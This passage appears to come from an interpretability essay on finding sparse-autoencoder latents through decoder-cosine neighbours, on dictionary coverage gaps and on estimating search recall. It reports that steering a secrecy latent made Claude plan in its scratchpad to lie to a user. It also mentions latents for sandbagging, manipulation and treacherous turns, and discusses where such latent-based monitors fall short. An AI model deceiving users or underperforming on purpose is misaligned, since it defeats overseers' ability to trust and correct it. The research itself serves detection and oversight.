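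Adding neighbours improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. Seventeen of the improvements were statistically significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient threshold. In a control experiment on toxicity, steering with randomly chosen latents from the pool instead of the neighbours gave success rates 2 to 6 points lower. Similarity between decoder directions therefore carried some useful information beyond membership of the pool.

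But this tests neighbours as a filter and gives little evidence about their use for searching, because the method considers only latents that already score fairly well by their activations. The latent for failing a test on purpose, at rank 1,100 in the invented list, could be selected only if its activations had already put it in the pool.

Liu and colleagues also list some of the neighbours with their labels, and these show how poor a guide the cosine can be:

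| Latent selected by score | Neighbour in the pool | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Strong frustration or anger | Profanity and strong negative emotions | 0.20 |
| Vulgar sexual expressions | Frustration or dissatisfaction | 0.28 |
| Medical test results | Punctuation marking pauses or changes in tone | 0.44 |
| Differing perspectives in relationships | Technical errors in programming | 0.44 |
| Differing perspectives in relationships | Women's health issues in the workplace | 0.54 |

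The pairs that make sense have the lower cosines. A researcher who read only neighbours above 0.3 would have kept the three odd pairs and dropped the two useful ones. These are a few examples from one task, and some labels may be wrong, but they are a good reason not to apply a single cut-off to every starting latent. Ranking each latent's neighbours separately and reading a fixed number of them is safer.

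### What a search can miss

A search can only find latents that are in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues tested how well their dictionary covered whole families of concepts, such as the boroughs of London. For each concept, they ran a prompt naming it through Claude 3 Sonnet and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a human rater judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept.

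This search found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Claude could name dozens of streets in many of them. The true coverage may be somewhat higher, because the search could have missed a latent that was only the sixth most active or had a poor explanation. The result still gives a rough idea of how many gaps to expect even for ordinary, well-documented places.

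Coverage could be worse for some safety-relevant concepts. The text used to train the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained no conversations in the format the model uses with its users. Many latents still responded to such conversations, but behaviour that appears only in them might lack a latent of its own.

Relevant latents can also be present but far apart in decoder space, since decoder directions and activations can vary independently. Ranking latents by how often they fire together with the starting latent would find some that the cosine list misses. A latent that fires instead of the starting latent on certain texts would be missing from this co-firing list but might appear in the cosine list.

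Finding a latent does not show how the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions about itself, such as how it feels, and filtered out latents that also fired on a question about the weather. One of the remaining latents represented artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. They warn against concluding that the model has malicious goals, because the model might use the same latent when explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

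Steering only partly resolves this. Clamping a latent for secrecy to five times its maximum made Claude plan in its scratchpad to lie to the user, so the latent can cause deceptive behaviour when forced far above its normal range. Showing that it contributes to deception in ordinary use would require catching the model in a lie, removing the latent's contribution and checking whether the lie disappears. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends using signals from latents only to select cases for closer review, alongside filters on the model's output.

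### Search recall

Search recall is the share of all the relevant latents in a dictionary that a search finds:

$$\text{search recall} = \frac{\text{relevant latents found}}{\text{relevant latents in the dictionary}}$$

Search recall differs from neighbour recall, which measures how well a layout preserves neighbours. If the only relevant latents in the invented example, besides the starting one, are the three good candidates and the missed latent, reading the top four gives a search recall of 3/4. Precision, the share of listed latents that are relevant, is also 3/4.

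Nobody appears to have measured the recall of decoder-neighbour searches. Precision is fairly easy to measure because the researcher only has to check the latents the search returns. Measuring recall requires knowing every relevant latent in the dictionary, including those nobody has found.

A practical substitute is to test whether the neighbour search would recover latents found by another method. OpenAI's ten latents would make a good test set. For each latent, researchers could record where the other nine rank by cosine similarity. Anthropic could do the same with its latents for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and hiding one's strength. Anthropic's latents come from two dictionaries for the same layer, so their cosines are comparable.

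Two independent searches also give an estimate of how many relevant latents both missed. For example, if a neighbour search finds 30 relevant latents and a comparison of activations finds 40, with 12 in common, then the neighbour search found 12 of the 40, or 30%. If that rate holds for all relevant latents, the dictionary contains about 30 / 0.3 = 100. The two searches together found 58, so they missed about 42.

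The estimate is probably too optimistic, because the searches are unlikely to be independent. Both methods easily find latents that fire often on clear examples, but both may miss rare ones. This makes the overlap larger than it would be for independent searches, so the estimate is too high for recall and too low for the number of relevant latents in the dictionary.

Recall also leaves out concepts that have no latent. If a dictionary has a latent for 60% of the relevant concepts and a search finds half of those latents, the search covers about 30% of the concepts.
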